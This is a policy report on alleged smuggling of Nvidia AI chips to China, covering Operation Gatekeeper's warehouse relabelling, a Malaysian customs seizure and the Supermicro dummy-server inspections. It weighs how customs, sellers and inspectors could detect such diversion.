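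This lie was useful because a domestic sale needs no export licence. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. Lenovo told The Wire China that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part.

Hsu went to North Carolina to inspect the boards on 12 November 2024. The boards left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. The shipping papers called them "Computer Servers". This slightly inaccurate description mattered less than the false destination, since an officer who opened a box would still have found computer hardware.

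The second order was for 300 baseboards, for a total of $55.6 million. Hsu told Lenovo they were for an AI company in Thailand, but the deposit money came from a Hong Kong logistics company, which The Wire China names as Fortune Global. The logistics company wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount two days later. If Lenovo had traced the deposit, it would have had a good chance of discovering that a Hong Kong company had supplied the money for a supposedly Thai order.

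BIS agents stopped the first 32 of these baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February. According to court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". The reason the agents picked it out is not public. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York, according to The Wire China.

### Operation Gatekeeper: the warehouses

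The company that ran the warehouses was working for a logistics firm in China. Its orders usually listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally describes. Before each shipment moved on, "engineers" came to test and inspect it.

O'Neill alleges that Gong hired these engineers and that their real job was to change the labels. They organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One of them told agents that he had done four or five such jobs, that Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, and that he had suspected it was "not a good thing". On 29 April 2025 a member of the chat reported that they had finished 60 units, apparently baseboards, which would hold 480 chips.

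On 10 May, a representative of the warehouse company told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two men put labels reading SANDKYAN over Nvidia's product codes. One of the men said the relabelling was for "export purposes". When the agent said he had thought they were there to test the products, the man replied that nothing was wrong with them.

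When agents came back on 13 May, all the pallets from the day before carried SANDKYAN labels. Somebody had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added outer labels that read "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan", with new serial numbers and QR codes. The agents found almost no paperwork for the goods. One invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s for delivery to Australia. Two bills of lading (carriers' receipts) that agents recovered from discarded packaging named a retailer in Massachusetts as the seller, so Hao Global was apparently not the only source.

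The agents then looked up the export filings of the New York shipping company that received the pallets. Since 12 March it had been declaring "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards", all marked as needing no licence, with the export control code left blank. The destination was an air freight facility near Toronto airport. The filings listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and its contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. A bill of lading from the same month, for three pallets of adapter groups, listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. Fox believes those pallets held Nvidia chips.

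### The inspection and the cover story

The people expecting the New Jersey goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Fox alleges that Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his company, and agreed to have them say nothing about China.

On 27 May the inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory and against photographs of Nvidia's labels and of relabelled boards. This was more thorough than almost any customs check, and the inspectors had good reason not to trust a label. The $1 million then arrived in an account the government had set up. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, and BIS detained everything.

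BIS values these goods at about $30.3 million. They included 91 baseboards with H200s, 20 with A100s and 31 servers. The government says it has seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the whole operation.

In early June, according to Fox, members of the network worked on an explanation to give BIS. In one version, a Singapore company had bought the goods from an American supplier and sold them to a second Colorado company, which had leased them to Yuan's firm for use in the United States. A planning document listed the problems with this story, describing the second Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand scrutiny and suggesting that it be given a simple website. The contracts, orders, invoices and correspondence that these sales would have produced were missing. Its writers also could not explain 100 H200 cards that belonged to a different owner, and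 they worried that BIS would obtain the Singapore company's bank records.

Yuan's part in this is open to argument, and a jury would have to decide it. In a voice message on 7 June he said that the "time is wrong" on some of the documents, and asked whether manipulating them would not be "quite obvious". Fox reads this as a conspirator spotting weak points in a false story. The defence could present it as a warning against telling one, and Yuan had written earlier that the company's response should be "based on the facts".

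The planning document is a fairly good guide to what an officer who has detained goods should ask for. The claimed owner should produce payment records and correspondence from before the detention, and the officer should get matching copies from the bank, the original seller and the carrier. A false owner can quickly write an invoice, but would need help from each of those companies to change their records.

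### One pallet of "contactor controllers"

In late May 2025, a smaller shipment of 85 A100 chips was in the offices of Yuan's company in Virginia, where an employee was secretly helping the investigators. One of the alleged conspirators asked this employee to replace the Nvidia labels with new ones. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to the investigators, but did not attach the replacements. He said Yuan had feared that fake labels would look suspicious.

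By 3 June the chips were in a New Jersey warehouse, labelled as "contactor controllers" (a contactor is a heavy-duty electrical switch). The warehouse's staff told BIS that they handled only imports, but the packing slip was for an export to Germany. After the agents' visit, the paperwork changed to show the chips going to Taiwan by air, with the Massachusetts retailer as the shipper. The documents described the contents of this one pallet as both contactor controllers and PCIe modules, components that plug into a computer.

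BIS detained the pallet on 6 June, two days before its flight. Agents opened all 26 boxes four days after the detention. The chips were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. When BIS asked for documents, the forwarder had none, and one of the alleged conspirators sent it a "PCIE Module Catalogue". The false product pages in the Taiwan case allegedly served a similar purpose.

### Where the cases stand

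Hsu faces up to ten years in prison and has agreed to cooperate. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but news reports do not appear to give a sentence.

Yuan faces up to 20 years for conspiring to break the export control law, and Gong up to ten for conspiring to smuggle. Their trial was due to start in Houston on 15 June 2026, but the judge postponed it without setting a new date during a dispute over White House records, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The defence argued that records of his deliberations might help show a client's innocence. Prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence for these sales in 2025. The judge ordered them to hand over the records, then withdrew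 the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Those June reports are the latest on either man's case.

A newer American case of the same kind is larger than Gatekeeper. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an indictment on 1 October against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling servers to China. Those charges are also unproven.

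### The Malaysian seizure

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, listed in the shipping papers as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the servers were being shipped between two Asian countries, which customs has not named, without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025.

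It also has not explained why officers chose this shipment. They may have picked it at random, noticed something in the papers or had a tip. The airport's customs director linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, one of which ended in June with the seizure of 72 servers at the same free trade zone, so officers may have been looking for similar shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values the chips seized in the linked cases at $25 million. Customs has called in a Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment to help with the investigation. The allegations have not reached a court.

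Goods in transit are particularly hard to check. The buyer and seller are both abroad, the cargo may spend only hours at the airport, and the local handling firm may know only what is in the papers. Malaysia's permit rule at least gives its officers a reason to stop a server whose papers are otherwise in order.

### Comparing value, weight and tariff code

AI servers are unusually valuable for their weight. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kg, so the 30 in Malaysia would have weighed about four tonnes and been worth roughly $3,100 per kilogram. Ordinary electrical components often cost tens of dollars per kilogram. Customs software can calculate the value per kilogram for every declaration and compare it with the usual range for the tariff code, without a physical inspection.

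However, the shipper also declares the value, and if that is as false as the description, the ratio looks normal. An officer who has another reason for doubt can ask for proof of payment and the insured value, since an owner may be reluctant to insure $12 million of servers for the price of cheap components.

Weight and piece counts are harder to falsify because the carrier can measure them. The March bill of lading in Gatekeeper covered three pallets, and the related papers listed 23 "adapter groups", or about eight per pallet. Adapters that large are worth questioning, but the officer has to know roughly how big the declared product should be, and a vague term like "adapter group" makes that difficult.

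### Reading the papers and cartons for clues

Several other clues in Gatekeeper were visible with every box still closed.

| Clue | Who could have noticed it | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export control code left blank | Customs | Many ordinary goods do not need one |
| No trace online of a brand called SANDKYAN | Anyone who read a label or invoice | Some small suppliers sell only to other companies |
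| Exporter's address is a co-working space | Customs, forwarder | Many new companies use one |
| Exporter in Colorado, contact person employed in Shenzhen | Forwarder | The exporter may use a foreign agent |
| Export waiting in a warehouse that handles only imports | Warehouse staff | Temporary storage |
| Two descriptions of the same pallet | Forwarder | A clerical mistake |

None of these would justify a seizure alone, but the first four all appeared around the New York company's exports, and together they would have justified opening a box. Fox, an investigator, judges from experience that leaving the code blank is a known tactic for hiding what a shipment contains. But a customs service that stopped every filing with a blank code would mostly stop honest exporters.

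### Opening selected boxes

If a whole shipment is falsely described, opening one box can be enough to find out. Officers have limited time, so the main problem is choosing which shipments to open. A shipment that mixes controlled chips with ordinary goods is harder to catch, because the officer may open a box that holds only ordinary goods.

The officer also has to recognise what is inside. In Gatekeeper the false labels were on the boards as well as the cartons, so somebody who opened a box would have found another label describing a SANDKYAN adapter. Reference photographs help, since a board with eight large modules looks nothing like a switch or a plug adapter, but they are less useful for identifying the exact model. BIS had custody of 23 Nvidia baseboards from New Jersey and still listed the part and model as unknown because the labels had been altered. The exact model matters more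 now that an H200 may qualify for a licence to China and a faster chip almost certainly will not.

### Matching serial numbers

A serial number can link a device at an airport to the sale it came from. If customs had asked about the baseboards in Hsu's first order, Lenovo's records could have shown that the buyer had declared an end user in the United States. Shipping the boards to Singapore contradicted that declaration.

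Customs cannot do this alone, because the records belong to the companies. Nvidia knows which chips and boards it sold to each server maker, and the server maker knows which machines it sold to each customer. Both treat their customer lists as confidential, but they could answer queries without handing the lists over. An officer would send a number and get back the product, the date of sale, the first buyer and the declared destination. The companies would need someone available to answer quickly at any time of day, because the goods may be on a plane in two hours.

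The officer also needs a genuine serial number to send. The labels in New Jersey covered Nvidia's barcodes, and the serial numbers on the cartons were new. Stickers can also end up on the wrong machine, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. The number stored in the device's electronics is more reliable, but someone has to power up the device to read it. For a complete server, this takes a suitable electricity supply and a technician. A bare baseboard also has to be installed in a compatible server, which few customs sheds are likely to have.

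A match is much more informative than a failure to match. If Nvidia recognises the number, the officer knows that "adapter" is a false description, or at least that the label came from an Nvidia product. If Nvidia does not recognise it, the goods may be real adapters or Nvidia boards with invented numbers, so an officer should not release a suspicious shipment on that basis.

### Seals on shipments

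A tamper-evident seal shows whether somebody has opened a box since the sender closed it. The boxes in New Jersey were sealed with tamper-evident tape, and the relabellers covered it with more tape. The seal did not fail, but nobody further along the route knew that the boxes should have had the manufacturer's tape intact, so nobody would have noticed its absence.

A seal is useful only if it has a unique number and the sender gives that number directly to whoever will check the seal on arrival. If the number travels only on the packing list, someone who replaces the seal can replace the list too. A photograph of the sealed box also helps.

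Seals are useful on servers shipped straight from the factory to the declared data centre, because nobody has a good reason to open them on the way. They are much less useful once a buyer has taken delivery. Hsu was entitled to open boxes he had bought, so a broken seal would have proved nothing against him. Customs officers also break seals, so they need to fit a new one and record its number so that the next inspector can tell the opening was official.

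### Advance data from forwarders

Forwarders learn about a shipment when somebody books it, which can be days before the export filing is due. The booking shows who is giving the instructions and who will pay, which often reveals more than the description of the goods. Employees of the New York shipping company told agents that an individual in Hong Kong was directing the exports to Canada. Anyone who had compared that with the filings, which listed an exporter in Colorado, would have had reason to ask who owned the goods.

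Forwarders could also report changes to a shipment's destination, recipient or shipper. All three changed for the pallet of A100s within three days of a visit by BIS. Legitimate shipments get rerouted too, but an officer who sees only the final documents cannot tell that anything changed. The forwarder would therefore have to keep the old documents and send them with the new ones.

This depends on forwarders asking for the information, and the New Jersey warehouse company had accepted pallets for months with only a weight and dimensions. A forwarder that asks may lose customers who dislike questions, unless its competitors have to ask too. The warehouse company's representative did eventually tell agents what was on the pallets, and had photographs of the engineers at work. If the company had had a contact to call and a rule requiring a description of the contents, it might have raised the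 matter in March, when the first boxes arrived.

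## How dummy servers were staged for inspections

US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro and several others filled rented warehouses with dummy servers for post-delivery inspections, after the real ones had gone to China.

In a staged inspection, the inspected party arranges the scene, stock or personnel to mislead the inspector. *United States v. Liaw* is probably the best-documented example involving AI servers. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and two are fugitives. Prosecutors say replica servers went undetected in Supermicro's own audit in August 2025. It is unclear whether they also deceived a BIS officer four months later.

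### The orders and the route to China

Prosecutors in New York unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who sat on Supermicro's board and was its senior vice president for business development, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. They also charged Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker they call a "fixer". Sun later pleaded guilty, but the rest of this account is the prosecutors' case, which no jury has heard.

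In the scheme alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the declared end user was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told Company-1's executives to order servers as if for their own business. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to NonPro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

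On this account, the servers did reach the declared buyer, so the delivery receipts could have been genuine. Anyone who checked only that the goods had arrived would have found nothing wrong.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that it spent $99.7 million in Supermicro's fiscal 2024, which ended that June, and ranked 11th among the company's customers. That leaves roughly $2.4 billion for the next 18 months, or about $130 million a month, which is more than it spent in all of fiscal 2024. Many AI companies grew quickly in this period, but a seller can check whether a customer has the large amounts of electricity and data-centre space that such fast growth requires.

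The fastest shipments came in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May. At $300,000 each, that would be 1,700 servers in about three weeks. Gerut quotes messages that suggest the shipments were rushed to beat new export restrictions, apparently the AI Diffusion Rule, which were due to start on 13 May. In January, Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" An honest customer in Southeast Asia would have had the same reason to hurry, so Supermicro's compliance staff could not have concluded much from the rush alone.

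Prosecutors have not named Company-1. In Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the matter identify it as OBON, a Bangkok company with a key part in Thailand's national AI effort, and say Alibaba was one of several end customers. Quartz (2026) notes that the March indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers. Neither report links Company-1 with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that prosecutors brought into the case in December.

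If Company-1 was in Thailand, Supermicro generally needed no licence to sell to it before November 2026, so Supermicro's own staff were responsible for most of the checking.

### Shipment holds, leases and a "friendly" auditor

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed, though the prosecutors' summary does not explain how each hold ended. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records and sent the compliance team false messages to show that Company-1 was the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the allocations.

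They also allegedly helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for the servers it was buying. In the Taiwan case, the buyer presented a quotation as a lease. A checker who insisted on a signed lease would have caught the quotation, but would have accepted the false leases if they looked right. Someone has to ask the landlord to confirm that a lease is real.

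The size of the orders would have made that fairly easy. At $300,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would need 83 MW at 10 kW each. If Company-1 bought mostly B200 servers at, say, $400,000 and 14 kW each, it would have had about 6,250, needing 88 MW. Either way, few data-centre operators in Southeast Asia could have supplied a new customer with that much power, and Supermicro could have called each of them.

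For the first audit Gerut describes, which began in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Supermicro. DIGITIMES reports that the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. A host who manages access decides which rooms, machines and staff the auditor sees, so even an honest auditor may see only what the host has prepared.

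Supermicro was under outside pressure to check its customers at the time. An investors' lawsuit, City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), cites December 2024 press reports that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and other large distributors to spot-check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its chips were reaching China.

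It is not clear whether this request led to the audit of Company-1. If it did, the US government's question went through Nvidia to Supermicro, where one of the people later charged allegedly chose who would answer it. Nvidia would have received a reassuring result and might have had no way of knowing who produced it.

The compliance team's holds were a more promising control because they stopped a sale while someone asked questions. But a hold protects the seller only if the sales side cannot lift it, and a founder with a seat on the board was among those pressing for the release of some of the company's largest orders.

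### The August 2025 audit

Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by putting dummy servers in Supermicro boxes at Company-1's warehouses. Gerut reports that Sun said the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

At least one auditor allegedly did not inspect the servers. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports that Sun took photos and videos of the staged servers for a member of the compliance staff while that person was, according to the indictment, "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

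Afterwards, Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and allegedly placed more orders days later.

The figure of 2,107 comes from a text by the man who had allegedly staged the scene. If the auditor relied on his pictures, there may have been no independent count of the boxes. Photographs are also weak evidence of quantity, because the same box can appear in several of them.

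Accounts also differ on how many of the units were replicas. Gerut reports hundreds, while the U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers to deceive the compliance team. Some of the 2,107 boxes may have held something else, or prosecutors may be counting more than one staging. The Justice Department's figure is safer to quote because it comes directly from the prosecutors.

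On the price assumptions above, Company-1 bought between 6,250 and 8,300 servers over the two years, so even a perfect count of 2,107 would have covered only about a quarter to a third of them. Some of the purchases may have come after August, and Supermicro may have checked others elsewhere. But an auditor should start from the number of servers sold and ask where each one is, because checking only what is in the warehouse can't show what is missing.

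Storing the servers in boxes was a warning sign, because an AI server earns nothing while it is packed and loses value as newer chips come out. At $300,000 each, 2,107 servers would have cost $632 million. A buyer may well have to store servers while it waits for a building or a grid connection, but Company-1 had allegedly supplied leases to show that it already had the capacity. An auditor who compared the leases with the warehouse stock could have asked why so much equipment was not in the data centres.

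### The December 2025 verification

In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to Company-1 to conduct a post-shipment verification. This was the first government visit to the company that prosecutors describe, and it came after most of the alleged diversion.

The Justice Department says some of the dummy servers from August were reused. In its account, Sun and another broker unboxed the dummy servers before the visit. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the servers, and repacked the servers in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

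The Justice Department and NonPro Archive both link this footage to the December visit. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, describes it before mentioning the Commerce Department's inspection, so readers could think it shows preparations for the August audit.

The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a sticker being moved from one machine's box to a different machine. The Justice Department does not say whether the stickers came from the servers that had gone to China or were copies. Either way, an inspector who matched a sticker's number to Supermicro's sales records would confirm only that the number was right, and the machine could still be anything. Both the replicas and their boxes had stickers, so an officer who opened a box and read the label inside could still have found a match.

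Sun was also at the inspection. According to Gerut, he allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered the BIS officer's questions. An officer could guard against this by asking in advance for the names of everyone attending and confirming them with their employers.

| | August 2025 audit | December 2025 verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who came | Supermicro's compliance staff, at least one of whom allegedly stayed off-site | A BIS officer |
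| What the defendants had allegedly prepared | Dummy servers in Supermicro boxes, in Company-1's warehouses | Some of the same dummy servers, with changed labels and serial stickers |
| What Sun allegedly did | Supplied photos and videos | Posed as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions |
| Known result | Sun reported success, and Liaw went on placing orders | None made public by prosecutors |

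BIS and Supermicro would have learned more if they had compared their records. Supermicro's auditors had pictures from August, and the officer inspected some of the same objects four months later. A replica with the same recognisable scratch but a different serial number in each set of pictures would have been hard to explain. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that anyone made this comparison at the time.

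### Whether the second staging worked

Press accounts often treat the December visit as a success for the defendants. In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that prosecutors accused Liaw of "successfully fooling inspectors" with a warehouse of fake servers. An earlier Fortune article (2026) describes thousands of replicas as a trick on government auditors. *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026) describes repeated deceptions of compliance staff and US authorities.

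The Justice Department is more cautious. It says the defendants staged thousands of replicas for Supermicro's compliance team and later used some of them "in an attempt to pass" the Commerce Department's inspection, but it does not say what the officer concluded. "Inspectors" in the May article may also mean Supermicro's auditors, whom prosecutors do describe as targets of the deception.

The timing also leaves the question open. A grand jury indicted the three men about three months after the visit, and by then investigators had the camera footage and many of the defendants' messages. The officer may have believed what he or she saw, and the footage may have come to light later. Or BIS may already have been suspicious and made the visit as part of its investigation.

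The case is therefore good evidence that replicas can pass a company audit, at least when the auditor is not physically present. It is much weaker evidence about government verifications, because showing that BIS officers cannot recognise a dummy server would require knowing what the officer in this case examined and recorded.

### Where the prosecution stands

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate US export control laws, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). He thereby admitted that a conspiracy existed and that he took part in it. The reports of the plea do not list every fact he accepted, so this report treats details such as the hair dryer and the false name as allegations. His plea also does not prove the case against anyone else.

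Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond while he awaits trial. Chang remains a fugitive. The most serious charge, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the one from March. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

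Shao is a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao, who is a fugitive, coordinated shipments to China and used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China.

### Megaspeed and the visits to its sites

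Supermicro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, around late February 2025. According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it had been unable to pass Supermicro's compliance process. Liaw allegedly responded by having Sun order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a company in Japan. He texted Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

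Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked whether he could "quickly order 256 servers".

If this is true, the compliance team had correctly identified a customer it should not supply, but the order came back under another name. A hold on a company's name alone is easy to get around. Prosecutors also allege that Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, so a seller who traced the money behind the Japanese company's order might have found the connection.

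Nvidia had publicly defended Megaspeed in October 2025, telling reporters that its staff had visited several of the company's sites and found a small commercial cloud business of a kind the export rules allowed. Shortly before the December 2026 indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips. He promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it had. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

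Nvidia's vetting before the visits also appears to have been lenient. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to Reuters's *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). Both are among the more useful warning signs a seller can find without a site visit. US and Singaporean authorities are now investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

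The visits do not necessarily contradict the indictment. A visitor to Megaspeed's sites could find a working cloud business and every server Megaspeed had bought in its own name. Servers ordered through Shao's companies or a company in Japan would not be on the visitor's list, so nobody would notice that they were missing. To account for those servers, Nvidia would have to trace the orders of the companies that bought them.

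### Supermicro's reply

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In its first statement, Supermicro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In Supermicro's letter to stakeholders (2026), chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes", which he said had deceived both federal authorities and its compliance team.

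The prosecutors' account supports part of this, since it also describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. But Liaw was a Supermicro director, Chang was a manager there, and the "friendly" auditor also worked for the company. Supermicro's statement that federal authorities were deceived is also weak evidence about the December visit. The company has an interest in showing that the replicas would have fooled anyone, and the authorities could have been misled by something else, such as the false end-user records.

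The Hialeah pension fund, an investor in Supermicro, alleges in a civil complaint that the company itself intentionally flouted the export rules and that illegal sales to China helped drive its growth. The court has not ruled on these claims. BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc*, a page by the investors' law firm, reports that in June 2026 Supermicro disclosed subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission and three US Attorney's Offices.

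In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid a $150,000 fine and separate penalties to the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The case gave the company good reason to know that a customer in a permitted country can pass goods on to a customer in a restricted one.

In April 2026, Supermicro announced an investigation into the conduct in the indictment and the company's wider trade compliance programme. Two independent directors would lead it, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The findings do not appear to be public. They could show several things that matter to other sellers, including who approved the release of each held shipment, who chose the auditors, and what the August audit report recorded as seen in person.

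### What each inspection tested

The entries below use the five claims about end use from the start of the report to distinguish what the inspectors examined from what they accepted. They are based on the prosecutors' account, which gives little detail about the late-2024 audit and omits much of what the BIS officer did.

| Claim | Late-2024 audit | August 2025 audit | December 2025 verification |
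|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is real | Taken on trust from a customer Supermicro already supplied | Partly tested: Company-1 had warehouses and people to show | Partly tested: the officer asked questions, but Sun allegedly answered under a false name |
| The goods arrived | No reliable test known | Tested only through boxes and pictures | Tested only through the stock on show, as far as is known |
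| They are the goods sold | No reliable test known | Taken on trust from labels and appearance | Serial stickers were on show; any further test is unknown |
| They are still there | Allegedly avoided, by keeping scrutiny away from the data centres | Tested by a count of units, which may have been Sun's own | Tested by a visit, with an unknown result |
| The declared user is using them | Taken on trust | Taken on trust: the units were in boxes | Taken on trust, as far as is known |

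If prosecutors are right, the first two claims were true. Company-1 existed, and it received real servers before sending them on. The August audit was supposed to establish the fourth claim, that the servers were still there. Counting boxes could establish this only if they contained the servers Supermicro had sold, which the auditors took on trust. Supermicro would have learned more from opening and testing ten randomly chosen units than from pictures of all 2,107.

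## Testing whether the hardware is the hardware that was sold

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case did not work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so an inspector could have exposed one by trying to switch it on.

Tests that use a server's electronics are much stronger than tests of its appearance, but they need electricity, a technician and more cooperation from the owner. The strongest is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a message that proves which chip it is.

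Inspectors can reserve the strongest tests for a sample of servers. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that auditors count all the servers at a site and then closely examine a few chosen at random.

### Tests that need no power

An inspector who only counts boxes is assuming that each one holds a server. Weighing some of them helps a little, but a box of the right weight could still hold something else.

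An inspector can compare the serial numbers on the outer labels with the seller's records. Numbers that are missing, repeated or unknown to the seller are a clear warning. Even if every number matches, the inspector is still assuming that each label belongs to the machine in the box.

The inspector has to unpack the machine to read the label on the chassis (the server's metal case), and will notice if the box is empty or holds a different product. But this label is also a sticker, and prosecutors allege that the replicas had such stickers too.

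An inspector who opens the chassis can see whether it contains processors, memory and a baseboard with eight AI chips. Large heat sinks normally hide the chips' markings, but the baseboard and other parts have their own serial numbers, which the server maker can compare with its record of what it installed. The inspector is still assuming that the parts work and that nobody has relabelled the boards, as happened in Operation Gatekeeper.

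Tom's Hardware reports that in some smuggling schemes, companies removed the AI chips from servers after an inspection. A later visit should therefore recheck some of the servers the inspector has already opened.

All of these tests are less useful when the inspector watches by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes video walkthroughs as cheaper than visits but easier to stage or manipulate, for instance with AI-generated footage.

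### Reading serial numbers from a running server

A server and its main components store serial numbers electronically. Once the server is running, an administrator can read each AI chip's serial number using the manufacturer's standard software.

There is often a second way to get this information, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the controller has its own network connection and can list the server's AI chips, so an inspector may be able to get an inventory while the server is working for a customer. But in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, Nvidia's chips give the controller only anonymous information about their health.

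Serial numbers read from the electronics show that the server works and reports the expected parts. The inspector still assumes that nobody has altered the stored numbers or the software that displays them. Starting the server from the inspector's own drive reduces dependence on the owner's software.

The inspector also needs a list to compare the serial numbers with. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the server had reached China.

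The match identified the sale, but only after reporters had obtained the numbers. An inspector who had taken Gigabyte's list to the customer's site in Malaysia could have asked to see that machine.

### Running a known workload

The inspector can also give the server a calculation, time it and check the answer. A suitable calculation is multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) with 32,768 rows each, which takes about 2 × 32,768³, or 70 trillion, operations. At its peak of 1,980 trillion operations a second, an H200 would need 36 milliseconds, so 10,000 such multiplications would take about six minutes, and somewhat longer in practice. The inspector can recalculate a random sample of the entries on a laptop to check the answers.

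Speed doesn't always distinguish one model from another. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200, but it has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB. A job that needs 120 GB on a single chip will run on an H200 but not on an H100.

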